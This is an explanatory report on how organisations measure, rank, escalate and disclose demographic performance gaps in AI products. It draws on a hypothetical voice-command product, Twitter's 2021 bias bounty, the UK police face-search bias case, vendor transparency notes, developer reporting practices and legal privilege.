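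These studies show that errors can make people abandon a feature, but not that errors make one demographic group leave a product faster than another. The monthly losses in the example are assumed, and are probably far too high for most products. People also leave because they move house or buy a different phone, and some badly served users stay because their employer chose the product or because the alternatives are no better.

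A company can test the assumption on its own product. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service, from 10 November to 8 December 2025. Some users got recommendations designed to keep people from leaving, others got ones designed to produce the most matches, and the researchers compared how many left. The voice-command company could give a better recogniser to a random half of the group C users it has identified and compare how many leave from each half.

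An easier check is to compare group C's share of new accounts with its share of active users. If group C makes up 2% of new accounts but 0.5% of active users, its members are leaving faster than others, though the team would have to ask them why. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of speech recognition in four parts of the United States, has suitable survey questions, which let people report, for example, that voice technology makes them repeat themselves or change how they talk.

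### Whose numbers to use

If the current mix of users partly reflects past failures, the team may want to weight each group by its share of the people the product is meant for instead. Suppose that in the country where the company sells the product, 80% of people speak group A's dialect, 10% speak B's and 10% speak C's. With those weights, the product's failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 12% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.2%, so it misses the 6% release criterion that it met with its current users. Among a million users with this mix, the project for group A would prevent 40,000 failures a week, the one for B 30,000 and the one for C 100,000, so even a team that only wanted to prevent the most failures would now choose the project for C.

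Current users have a strong claim to priority because they are having the failures now. Most of the 100,000 failures in the calculation would happen to people who haven't bought the product and may never want it. The company should use current user numbers to estimate how much harm a gap is doing this week. Intended users are the better basis for a release criterion, because otherwise a product can pass by driving away the people it fails. The team should take the numbers for intended users from a census or an independent survey where it can, because a sales forecast based on market tiers would leave out many of the people missing from the current user base.

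Neither count includes people affected by a product they never chose. Madaio and colleagues use the term "direct stakeholders" for everyone who uses or operates a system or whom someone else's use could directly affect. The fraud-detection team's customers were money-transfer companies, and its technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric". A count of customers would include only a few companies, but everyone whose payments the system checked was at risk. For a gap in wrong fraud alerts, the team should count honest payers in each group.

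Such people often can't protest by leaving. Someone whose photo is in a police database has no account to cancel, so the vendor won't see usage fall when its false matches rise. The voice-command product has a milder version of the problem. If a guest from group C visits a group A household and can't turn on the lights, the usage log counts the failure under group A.

### How Twitter scored the number of people affected

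In 2021, Twitter had to turn these considerations into a score. Users had complained the year before that its software for cropping photos was racially biased, and the company's researchers had found that it favoured lighter-skinned people and women. Twitter then held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition, modelled on the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws (Twitter, 2021). It gave entrants the model, its code and a week to find further harms. Chowdhury told Tech Brew (2021) that the scoring rubric was the hardest part, because researchers had classified harms but done little to assign them values.

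*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how the scheme scored entries. An entry earned base points for the type of harm, with more for stereotyping or under-representation than for damage to someone's reputation or finances. Multipliers then increased the score for, among other things, greater damage, more affected users, a higher likelihood of harm and a clear demonstration.

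In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő, an entrant and computer scientist at Cambridge, tested the software on photos from households with different incomes. It tended to favour poorer households in photos of rooms and richer ones in photos of objects. Verő estimated the entry's score by multiplying 63 base points by the sum of five multipliers, including 1.3 for affected users: 63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 396.9.

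The number of people affected makes little difference in this calculation. Lowering the multiplier for affected users from 1.3 to 1.0 would reduce the score by 5%, to 378. Even if the multipliers were multiplied together, the same change would reduce the score by only 23%. By contrast, a raw count gives group A 45 times the weight of group C. The multiplier's narrow range lets a severe harm to a small group outrank a mild harm to a large one, while still giving some weight to the number of people affected.

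The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, nevertheless objected to the multiplier. According to Kucenko and colleagues, it argued that rewarding larger numbers of affected people discourages the search for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The results suggest that the multiplier didn't deter everyone. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* reports that one recognised entry showed the software cropping out elderly and disabled people, and another showed it preferring Latin script to Arabic. But Twitter never published the winners' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the multiplier mattered, and the company held no further public bounty.

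Verő's entry also shows how much depends on who counts as "affected". Verő claimed 1.3, arguing that the harm could affect all users because anyone might see a misleading crop. An entrant who counted only the households that the crops misrepresented could have claimed less for the same bias.

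## Severity, ownership and escalation inside the organisation

The voice-command team has chosen the project that would halve group C's failure rate. The project still needs an owner, a date and a rule for deciding when it is finished. Software teams normally record these in a defect report, but the usual form is designed for bugs that an engineer can trigger at will. Group C's defect is a failure rate, and most of the group's commands work.

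### A defect report for group C

Suppose the team has tested the current version on 700 commands from 140 speakers in group C, five from each, and 140 of the commands failed. If the outcomes of commands from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is about as informative as 500 independent commands.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | One in five commands from speakers of dialect C fails |
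| Requirement | No more than 10% of any group's commands fail |
| Measured rate | 20% (group A: 5%) |
| Sample and interval | 140 failures in 700 commands from 140 speakers; 95% interval 16.7% to 23.7% |
| Steps to reproduce | Run version 4.2 on stored test set C with default settings. Two speakers of the dialect mark each result, using the scoring guide. Expected: at most 70 failures. Actual: 140 |
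| People affected | About 20,000 weekly users, who have 40,000 failures a week; also guests and people who gave up on the product |
| Known causes | Noise accounts for about 4 of the 15 points between groups A and C |
| Severity | 2 |
| Owner | The head of speech recognition, by name |
| Deadline | 12 weeks after the report opens; after that, the head of product decides |
| Closing condition | At most 10% of commands fail in each of two successive samples, each with 700 commands from 140 new speakers |

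The steps to reproduce are the part that differs most from an ordinary bug report. An engineer who tries five of group C's commands has about a one in three chance of seeing all five work, and might then close the report as "cannot reproduce". Running the whole stored set reproduces the failure rate.

The owner of a performance gap has to be someone who can change the training data and hold back a release. If the report goes to a fairness specialist who can do neither, the specialist can only remind others to act.

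The closing condition requires two samples because a product that still has the defect could pass one by luck. A product that failed on 12% of group C's commands would pass a single test about 8% of the time, but two in a row less than 1% of the time. A product with a true failure rate of 8% would pass both about nine times in ten. At 10%, the rate the planned project should achieve, a product would pass both only one time in four, so the engineers need to aim for a lower rate.

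### A severity ladder made of rates

Many companies rank defects by severity, and the level determines how they respond. The levels for ordinary bugs describe events, such as a crash or a misplaced button, but a company can define the levels for demographic performance gaps by the affected group's failure rate.

| Severity | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A group exceeds its limit for an error that can injure people, cost them money or put them under suspicion | Turn the feature off or restore the previous version within a day |
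| 2 | More than 15% of a group's commands fail | Fix within 12 weeks, with no launch in new markets until then |
| 3 | More than 10% and up to 15% fail | Fix within 26 weeks |
| 4 | Every group is within its limit, but one group's rate has risen by more than chance would explain | Find the cause before the next release |

Group C's defect is severity 2. The whole confidence interval lies above 15%, so the rating probably isn't due to an unlucky sample. Group B's defect, at 12%, is severity 3. If the product takes orders by voice and accepts the wrong speaker too often for group C, that defect is severity 1, even though it is much rarer than a failed command, because the account holder pays for an order someone else placed.

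The ladder leaves out the number of users so that defects that affect small groups can reach the upper levels. The company can use the number of people affected to order defects within a level.

Severity is also the easiest field to bargain over, since changing a 2 to a 3 takes no work and gives the team 14 more weeks. Someone outside the team should have to approve a reduction in severity, and the report should keep the old level and the reason for the change.

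### Release blocks and regression tests

A release block stops a version from shipping until it meets a condition. Before a product's first launch, the company can block release until every group is within its limit. Once the product is on sale, the same rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a new version cuts group C's failure rate from 20% to 17%. Blocking it because 17% is still above the 10% limit would leave group C with the old version and 6,000 more failures a week.

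A better rule for blocking updates is the safeguard against levelling down, which doesn't allow any group's failure rate to rise. The company can enforce the 10% limit by holding back something it wants, such as a launch in a new market. If it goes ahead anyway, it should write an exception that names the person who accepts the defect, the reason, the protection for affected people in the meantime, and an end date, so that the exception doesn't become the new requirement.

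To find out whether a new version is worse for some group, the team runs a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to catch anything that has stopped working. The team needs to rerun all 700 recordings and compare the two versions on each one. If it reran only the 140 that failed, engineers could fix all of them without noticing that they had broken commands that used to work.

Suppose the new version fixes 30 of the clips that failed and breaks 50 that worked. Group C's failure rate rises from 20% to 22.9%. If the versions were equally good, the 80 clips whose results changed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 50 would occur about 3% of the time. If the team had tested each version on a different sample of 700, chance would produce a difference this large about 19% of the time, and the team would probably have dismissed it. Both percentages are calculated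 as if the clips were independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker when several changed clips come from one speaker.

Stored recordings become less useful as engineers learn what is in them and tune the product to them. The closing condition therefore requires new speakers, and the team should also replace part of the stored set periodically.

### Monitoring a group after release

Ordinary monitoring counts crashes automatically. A misheard command often leaves no similar record, and the logs don't include users' dialects. The team could instead ask 300 users from group C to join a panel and, with their consent, count how often they immediately repeat a command.

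If each panel member gives 10 commands a week and repeats 15% of them, the weekly repeat rate will typically vary by about 0.9 points by chance. An alarm set at 17.7%, three times that far above the average, would seldom go off falsely. The same change would add only about 0.05 points to the figures for the whole product, which nobody would notice.

The alarm is good at catching a bad release but not a slow decline. A lasting rise of 1 point would take more than half a year, on average, to set it off, so the team still has to repeat the full test. The team should also count the panel members who stop using the product.

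### Reports from users, support staff and bounties

Many gaps first reach a company as a complaint from one person. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the voice-command company gets 450 complaints a week from group A, 96 from group B and 40 from group C. Support staff who rank problems by volume will see mostly group A's, even though group A sends 0.5 complaints per 1,000 users each week, compared with 1.2 for group B and 2 for group C.

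The company can calculate those rates only if it knows who is complaining. Support staff could use a separate code for "the product doesn't understand this speaker" and offer the caller a place in the test panel. Without such a code, they are likely to close the ticket after advising the caller to speak more clearly. A cluster of complaints is a good reason to run a test, though it can't replace one.

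Entrants in a bounty, such as Twitter's 2021 competition on photo cropping, search for failures and submit their most convincing examples. Engineers can reproduce these examples, but a submission doesn't show how common the failure is, since the entrant may have tried 1,000 inputs to find five bad ones. The team should treat each entry as a hypothesis and measure the failure rate for the affected group before setting the severity.

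Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD lists customer feedback, incident response and outside research among the ways the company finds risks, alongside planned work such as impact assessments. Getting findings from these sources to someone who must act on them is harder.

### Microsoft's escalation duties

Goal RS3 of Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires teams to list their sources of information about failures after release, including alerts from usage data, a way for customers to report problems and a way for the public to give feedback. Public feedback matters for people who never chose the product, such as someone whose photo is in a police database.

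For each source, the team writes a procedure that covers:

- how to reproduce failures;
- which events to watch, and how often to review them;
- how to rank events for review and response, and how quickly to resolve them;
- how high-priority issues reach the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's central office for such questions;
- what customer service staff need to know.

Teams must also keep repeating the evaluations they ran before release, including the comparisons between groups. If a product no longer meets a target, they consult the reviewers named in its impact assessment and carry out a plan to close the gap. A separate goal, RS2, requires them to record how long it would take to turn off a feature or restore an earlier version everywhere. The voice-command company would need this information for a severity 1 defect.

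As worded, the duty to make a plan doesn't cover Group C, because it applies to targets that are "no longer satisfied" and the voice-command product never satisfied this one. The case does fall under the broader duty to escalate "unresolved issues" to the central office. But the Standard doesn't define when an issue becomes unresolved, and each team sets its own times for resolving problems. A company that copies RS3 should add a date after which a defect is escalated automatically, as in the model report.

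Under the Standard, the Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed when a system can't meet the extra quality requirements that a sensitive use imposes. For other escalated issues, RS3 doesn't specify who decides or how soon.

A more recent Microsoft training page, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes a trigger that helps internal teams and customer-facing staff recognise a sensitive use that may need escalation. That route is for questionable uses, though, so a music request that fails for one dialect probably wouldn't qualify.

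Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes separate chapters for developers and deployers in the revised Standard. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its staff must assess the supplier's documentation, monitor performance and incidents, and take corrective action. This addresses a common ownership problem. Without such duties, if the voice-command company had bought its recogniser, it and the supplier could each wait for the other to fix group C's results.

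### An internal audit

An escalation route works better if someone outside the product team can examine the evidence. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a five-stage internal audit that follows a system through development. Auditors first examine the system's intended use and possible harms (scoping), identify the people involved in building it (mapping), and collect documents about its data and model (artifact collection). They then test the system, weigh the risks against the company's principles, and draw up a plan to reduce them (reflection). Each stage produces documents that later staff can use to trace a decision.

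The method borrows techniques from industries such as aerospace, including failure mode and effects analysis, which Microsoft also recommends. Engineers list the ways a system could fail and rate each for severity and likelihood. For a demographic gap, they have to rate likelihood within the group. Group C's failed commands would look rare at 0.4% of all the product's commands, but they are 20% of the commands from group C.

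Internal auditors can see training data and unreleased versions that outsiders can't, so they may catch a gap before launch. But they also work for the company whose product they judge. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest. They propose an auditing method but don't measure whether it leads companies to fix more defects. A company that adopts the method still has to decide whether auditors can stop a release or only advise against it.

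### The UK police face search

The UK Police National Database is a case in which an organisation measured a gap well and then had to act on the result. Officers use its search function to compare a photo of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million police custody photos. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results. The search software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5.

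The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photos of 401 people recruited from acting and extras agencies and the Police Cadets, and about 180,000 real custody photos. The custody photos came in equal numbers from six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who weren't, where any candidate above the threshold is a false positive.

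With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The laboratory found the gaps when it looked at false positives.

| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
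| False positives, Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| False positives, white women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positives, white men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right person found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is 5.5%, and nearly all of those false positives are women. The often-quoted ratio of more than 100 between the Black and white rates is imprecise, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error just as large, which suggests that one person accounts for all the white false positives. The difference between the rates is still well beyond chance. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the gap then appeared in missed matches, with the software finding 83.0% of Black men and 99.0% of Asian men.

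The innocent person in a false match usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photo. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the people wrongly returned as the top match, at a threshold of 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women would be 9% of these people, although they account for about 1% of arrests among the six groups, while White men would be 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The real database doesn't hold equal numbers from each group, so the actual shares will differ.

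### From the first finding to the replacement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory gives the Home Office its first findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their national council orders a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | The council reverses the order; Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
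| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |
| November 2026 | The Home Office announces that forces can start using a replacement in 2027 |

The policing minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Jones, 2026, in *Police*) gives the dates for the Home Office and its ministers. Wilding and Boffey pieced together the reversal from National Police Chiefs' Council documents. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful. The council acknowledged in the documents that the change had also significantly reduced the bias.

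At 25,000 searches a month, the drop means about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. How much that mattered depends on how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, which the two percentages don't show because they include both right and wrong leads. In the laboratory's test, even moving from the lowest threshold to the highest lost only about 8% of the right matches, while the police lost three-quarters of their leads, so most of the lost leads may have been wrong. But security-camera pictures are worse than the laboratory's photos and may get lower scores even when they match, in which case the stricter setting also removed many correct leads. Police could have checked by following up a few hundred of the lost leads and counting how many were right.

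The software was old by then. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that Cognitec had released version 5.5 in 2020 and had since reached version 5.9. Cognitec told the site that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The company has an interest in saying so, but NIST's results offer some support. The false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over was 1.9% for an algorithm Cognitec submitted in 2018 and 0.5% for one it submitted in 2024. Neither algorithm was the one in the police product, so an upgrade would have needed its own test.

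The Home Office chose to replace the software with an algorithm from another vendor, Idemia. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office reports that the algorithm is highly accurate at some settings, with no significant difference between groups, and promises to monitor fairness in use. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) ran the test on the same Metropolitan Police dataset, so the results don't show how the algorithm performs on poor security-camera pictures.

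In December 2025, the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be operational in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, delayed this to 2027 and called the algorithm "without bias", a stronger claim than the test supports.

### The arguments over the reversal

The police and the Home Office have a serious case for face search, because unsolved crimes harm people too and the search is fast. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which face search typically cut identification time from about 14 days to minutes. The factsheet also gives the example of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. Officers arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence.

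The main defence against the charge of bias is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both treat the match as intelligence rather than evidence. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the system. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the face searches.

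Critics answer that the police knowingly kept using a biased system. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, called this "deeply troubling". APCC, the association of police and crime commissioners, also knew of no individual whom the bias had harmed, but attributed that to luck rather than good safeguards. A count of wrongful arrests also misses people whom officers question and release. Outside bodies couldn't check the safeguards while they didn't know about the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO learned of the problem about 20 months after the Home Office did.

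The inspectorate's 2026 findings weaken the defence that human checks are enough. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises them. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Inspectors found that in some cases officers relied too heavily on a match and did too few other checks. They also found that police didn't always record their searches, that forces kept custody photos they should have deleted, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

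The missing records matter because the government had asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. If an officer doesn't record why someone became a suspect, neither that person nor an inspector can trace the decision to a false match. The small number of known harms is therefore only weak evidence that the checks worked. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the regulator's own audits found similar gaps in record keeping and senior oversight.

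### The missing step

Much of an ordinary defect process was in place. The Home Office commissioned a good test, police chiefs applied a quick fix in the month they learned of the bias, and the Home Office bought a replacement. But the laboratory's definition of a fair system had no numerical requirement. Under it, a system is fair if the differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected. When forces complained, the council could weigh a precise loss of leads against a bias that had no agreed limit.

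The more damaging omission came in October 2024, when a council of police chiefs withdrew the fix while the defect was still there. A sound process would have required a written exception from someone who didn't benefit from that decision. Instead, the council gave way to complaints from police forces that wanted more leads, and no one represented the people who might become suspects.

Escalation alone didn't solve this. Ministers learned of the bias in the same month as the reversal, but Jones's answer doesn't establish whether they approved the reversal. An exception would have required someone to sign for the decision and review it on a fixed date. It might have been partly justified. The council could have allowed the lower threshold for murder and rape but not for shoplifting, required a second trained operator to review each match, told the regulator, and set a date for testing the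 newer Cognitec version.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The case shows that a force can treat possible bias as a reason to stop using a system before anyone has proved harm, although pausing live cameras is easier than restricting a national database that every force uses.

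The government now plans to require independent bias tests and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would determine the "acceptability of individual technological applications". Until the law specifies who decides, the next police council may again decide for itself whether to accept more bias in exchange for more leads.

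## What is published, and the legal risk of writing a gap down

The voice-command company's defect report shows that one in five of group C's commands fails. Customers won't learn this unless the company tells them, someone leaks the report or a court orders its release. Large sellers of machine-learning services publish documents about how their products perform, with names such as service card, transparency note and system card. These documents vary widely in how much they reveal about differences between groups.

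### Amazon's card for face matching

AWS's service card for Rekognition face matching includes the results mentioned earlier from iBeta, an outside laboratory. iBeta tested six groups, and in the group with the lowest rate the software recognised 99.97185% of matching pairs at a similarity threshold of 95. The card is an improvement on 2019, when Amazon disputed the audit of its gender classifier without giving an error rate for any group.

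A buyer can infer that the best and worst groups' rates of missed matches differed by at most 0.028 percentage points, because no group can score above 100%. This tiny absolute gap is reassuring for a bank that compares good selfies with passport photos at the same threshold.

The ratio between groups is unknown, because AWS gives only the lowest rate. The worst-served group missed about one match in 3,550, but the best-served group might have missed one in 3,600 or one in 100,000. The card also doesn't identify the worst-served group. AWS says it worked to improve results for the groups on which Rekognition did least well, so it presumably knows which they are. A customer whose users mostly belong to one of those groups can't tell from the card that they have reason to do extra testing.

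The card also doesn't give the number of photos, so the figure of 99.97185% may be less precise than its five decimal places suggest. If it came from one miss in 3,552 pairs, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about one in 20,000 to one in 630. If it came from 100 misses in 355,200 pairs, the interval would narrow to between one in 4,300 and one in 2,900.

Searching a large collection is harder than comparing two photos. Suppose a customer searches a million faces for someone who isn't there, and every comparison has the worst group's false match rate of about one in 830,000. The search would return 1.2 wrong faces on average, and about seven in ten such searches would return at least one. AWS warns that larger collections carry more risk of lookalikes, but the card has no error rates for searches.

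The laboratory used only clear, well-lit photos. AWS's example of a harder case is a doorway camera that takes darker, blurrier pictures than a phone, and AWS advises customers to test on their own images. AWS also tests by age but gives no results by age. The card describes the release current on 30 October 2024. AWS cautions that changes to the service may change its outputs, so a buyer in December 2026 should ask for results from the version on sale.

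### Microsoft's duty to publish, and two of its notes

Requirement F1.9 of Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires the company to tell customers which groups may fall below the minimum performance level, which differences may exceed the maximum, and any justifiable factors that explain them. For a platform service, which other companies build into their own products, this information goes in a public transparency note. If the voice-command company followed F1.9, it might write: "About 20% of commands from speakers of dialect C fail, compared with 5% for dialect A. Background noise accounts for about 4 points of the difference."

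F1.9 requires only "information", not those percentages. It also applies only to gaps that exceed the team's own targets, so a team with a lenient target may have nothing to publish. F2.9, the matching rule for systems that allocate loans or jobs, is stricter because it covers any remaining difference.

The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Use cases for Speech to text*, the transparency note for its speech recogniser, gives no error rates by group. Microsoft lists accents among the causes of errors and says it tests each version to make sure there is no "large gap", but it doesn't define "large". It says "more granular fairness results are coming soon". Microsoft also requires each new model to reduce the word error rate by at least 5% relative to the old one. In the voice-command product, a similar rule for failed commands would allow a release that cut group A's failure rate from 5%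 to 4.6% but raised group C's from 20% to 22%.

Microsoft has published more in its *Speech-to-text fairness information*, which introduces an assessment by age and gender that the company designed with outside sociolinguists. A customer worried about dialect would still need other evidence, even though the best-known finding about commercial speech recognisers, including Microsoft's, is the performance gap between Black and white speakers.

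The June 2026 version of the transparency note for Microsoft's face recognition service gives no error rates for demographic groups. It does include a warning that the service has "not been heavily tested" on people under 18 or over 65. A care home would learn from this that it should run its own test, but not how many residents the system might fail to recognise.

A companion page, Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, gives expected false positive rates for each threshold, such as one in 100,000 at the default of 0.5. These rates are theoretical and combine all groups. Microsoft offers customers a software notebook for measuring group results on their own data. At the default threshold, a customer would need photos of about 1,400 people from each group, and would have to compare every pair within each group, to expect about ten false matches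 per group. Few small customers could do that, but Microsoft could run the test once for all of them.

Microsoft wrote in a 2022 post, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, that it was working out how to present demographic disparities to customers. Four years later, a reader of the face recognition note can't tell whether every gap is within Microsoft's targets or the company has left some out. Including the targets and results in the note would remove the doubt.

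Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes new templates for application and platform cards. The company has published 20 of these cards since January. They cover a product's capabilities, its limitations and what customers should do to use it responsibly. The cards will help users like those in group C only if the limitations they list include error rates by group.

### How often developers report unequal performance

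Developers of chat models usually publish a system card, a report of test results, with a new model. The name-swapping test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers gender stereotypes but not differences in accuracy.

Such omissions are common. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published with new general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They did the searches between July and October 2025, and interviewed ten people who worked for developers. They scored the reports on seven topics, including unequal performance across groups:

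- 0 for no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention;
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

Two annotators independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score 85% of the time.

Of the 186 release reports, 121 (65%) had no evaluation of unequal performance. The other 65 may not have tested dialect, age or sex, because a comparison between languages also counts as an evaluation. Companies averaged 0.70 on this topic, which is below the score for a vague mention. The quarterly average stayed between about 0.5 and 1.0 from late 2023 to September 2025, with no clear trend, while reporting on stereotypes and other bias declined.

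The dataset has 386 entries in which an outsider evaluated a model for unequal performance, compared with at most 103 from developers (65 release reports and 38 later entries). Outsiders also gave more detail. Google's own reports averaged 1.33 on this topic, while outside evaluations of its models averaged 3.0. For Anthropic, the averages were 0.67 and 2.9.

The difference in detail comes partly from how the researchers searched. They looked for outside work on these topics and, apart from leaderboards, kept mainly peer-reviewed papers. Outside evaluations that ignored unequal performance therefore didn't appear under that topic, while developers who ignored it scored zero. As a result, the study can't show what share of outside evaluations check for gaps. The 65% figure doesn't have this problem, but it measures what developers published, and some may have run tests they kept private.

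One employee of a for-profit developer said in an interview that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Reuel and colleagues conclude that fear of legal and reputational harm discourages disclosure, and suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith.

### Why a written record worries lawyers

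A defect report can show a court that a gap existed, who knew about it and when. Suppose the voice-command company advertises a product that "understands every English speaker" six months after the head of speech recognition opened the report on group C. A customer suing over misleading advertising would want that report as evidence. In its Standard, Microsoft tells teams to "communicate with care about system benefits" and to follow any guidance from their attorney.

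The Standard also tells teams to consult an attorney about reducing gaps, including "how you will identify and document tradeoffs". US discrimination law helps explain this advice. An employer can be liable for disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative that did less harm.

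Suppose an employer transcribes job interviews and compares two recognisers, with 90% of applicants from group A and 10% from group C.

| | Errors, group A | Errors, group C | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser X | 4% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Recogniser Y | 5% | 9% | 5.4% |

If the employer chooses X and the dialect is closely linked to ethnicity, a memo with this table could help a rejected applicant prove that a better alternative existed. If the employer chooses Y, the same memo could help the employer show that it took the problem seriously.

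Lawyers also have to check the remedy. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that lowered the pass mark for one ethnic group to make up for bad transcripts could therefore violate the Act. Training the recogniser on more speech from that group carries much less legal risk.

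A company that leaves a gap unmeasured avoids creating an incriminating document, but it can still face legal action. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. FAS reports that federal regulators banned the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. In its 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission also accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system's accuracy before using it.

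Outsiders can also measure gaps in a product that its maker hasn't tested for them, as academics did with commercial face and speech software. The company then learns about the gap when its customers do, before it has had a chance to fix it.

### Testing under legal privilege

Some companies have their lawyers commission bias tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

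The best argument for testing this way is that a company worried about legal risk may not allow any other kind of testing. Early results are also often wrong. An engineer who finds 8 failures in 40 commands might email colleagues that the product "discriminates against group C", and a larger sample might then show a much smaller gap. A lawyer can help the team check the result before anyone draws a legal conclusion from it. Privilege also exists to protect frank advice about whether a gap is unlawful or whether to settle a claim.

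But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A company may be able to withhold a letter to its lawyer about group C's failures, but it can't refuse to answer questions about the failures just because the letter mentions them.

Ordinary testing does not become privileged just because a lawyer's name is on the contract. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had a security firm investigate under its lawyers' direction. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even if it had not expected a lawsuit. A company that tests every release for performance gaps would probably face the same objection.

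Secrecy also makes the gap harder to fix. Engineers need the failed recordings, support staff need to know which complaints belong together, and whoever approves releases needs the group's error rate. But the more widely the company shares a privileged report, the weaker its claim to confidentiality. If it later wants to prove in court that it tested carefully, it will usually have to reveal the tests, including those with poor results. Protection also varies by jurisdiction. In the European Commission's competition investigations, for example, privilege doesn't cover advice from in-house lawyers.

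For the voice-command company, the arguments favour keeping the tests, the defect report and the repairs in its normal records, and asking for legal advice separately. The report should state what the team measured, such as "140 of 700 commands failed", and leave the question of discrimination to the lawyers. The company gives up some protection this way, but probably not much, since a routine test was unlikely to be privileged.

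### Documentation duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation that includes the system's accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant for. Where appropriate, their instructions to customers must also cover performance for those groups. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to regulators on request.

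These duties and the Act's rules on data and bias both start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for certain regulated products. A voice assistant that turns on lights is not high-risk, so the Act won't require its maker to record group C's failures. A vendor of software that screens job applicants will need such records, and if it starts testing now, it can fix some gaps before it has to document them.

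Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, how they looked for bias in their data and an estimate of the model's energy use. The Act's list doesn't include accuracy for each group. Regulation does seem to lead companies to publish documents. For example, Microsoft published a model card and a summary of training data for its image generator MAI-Image-1 under the EU's code of practice.

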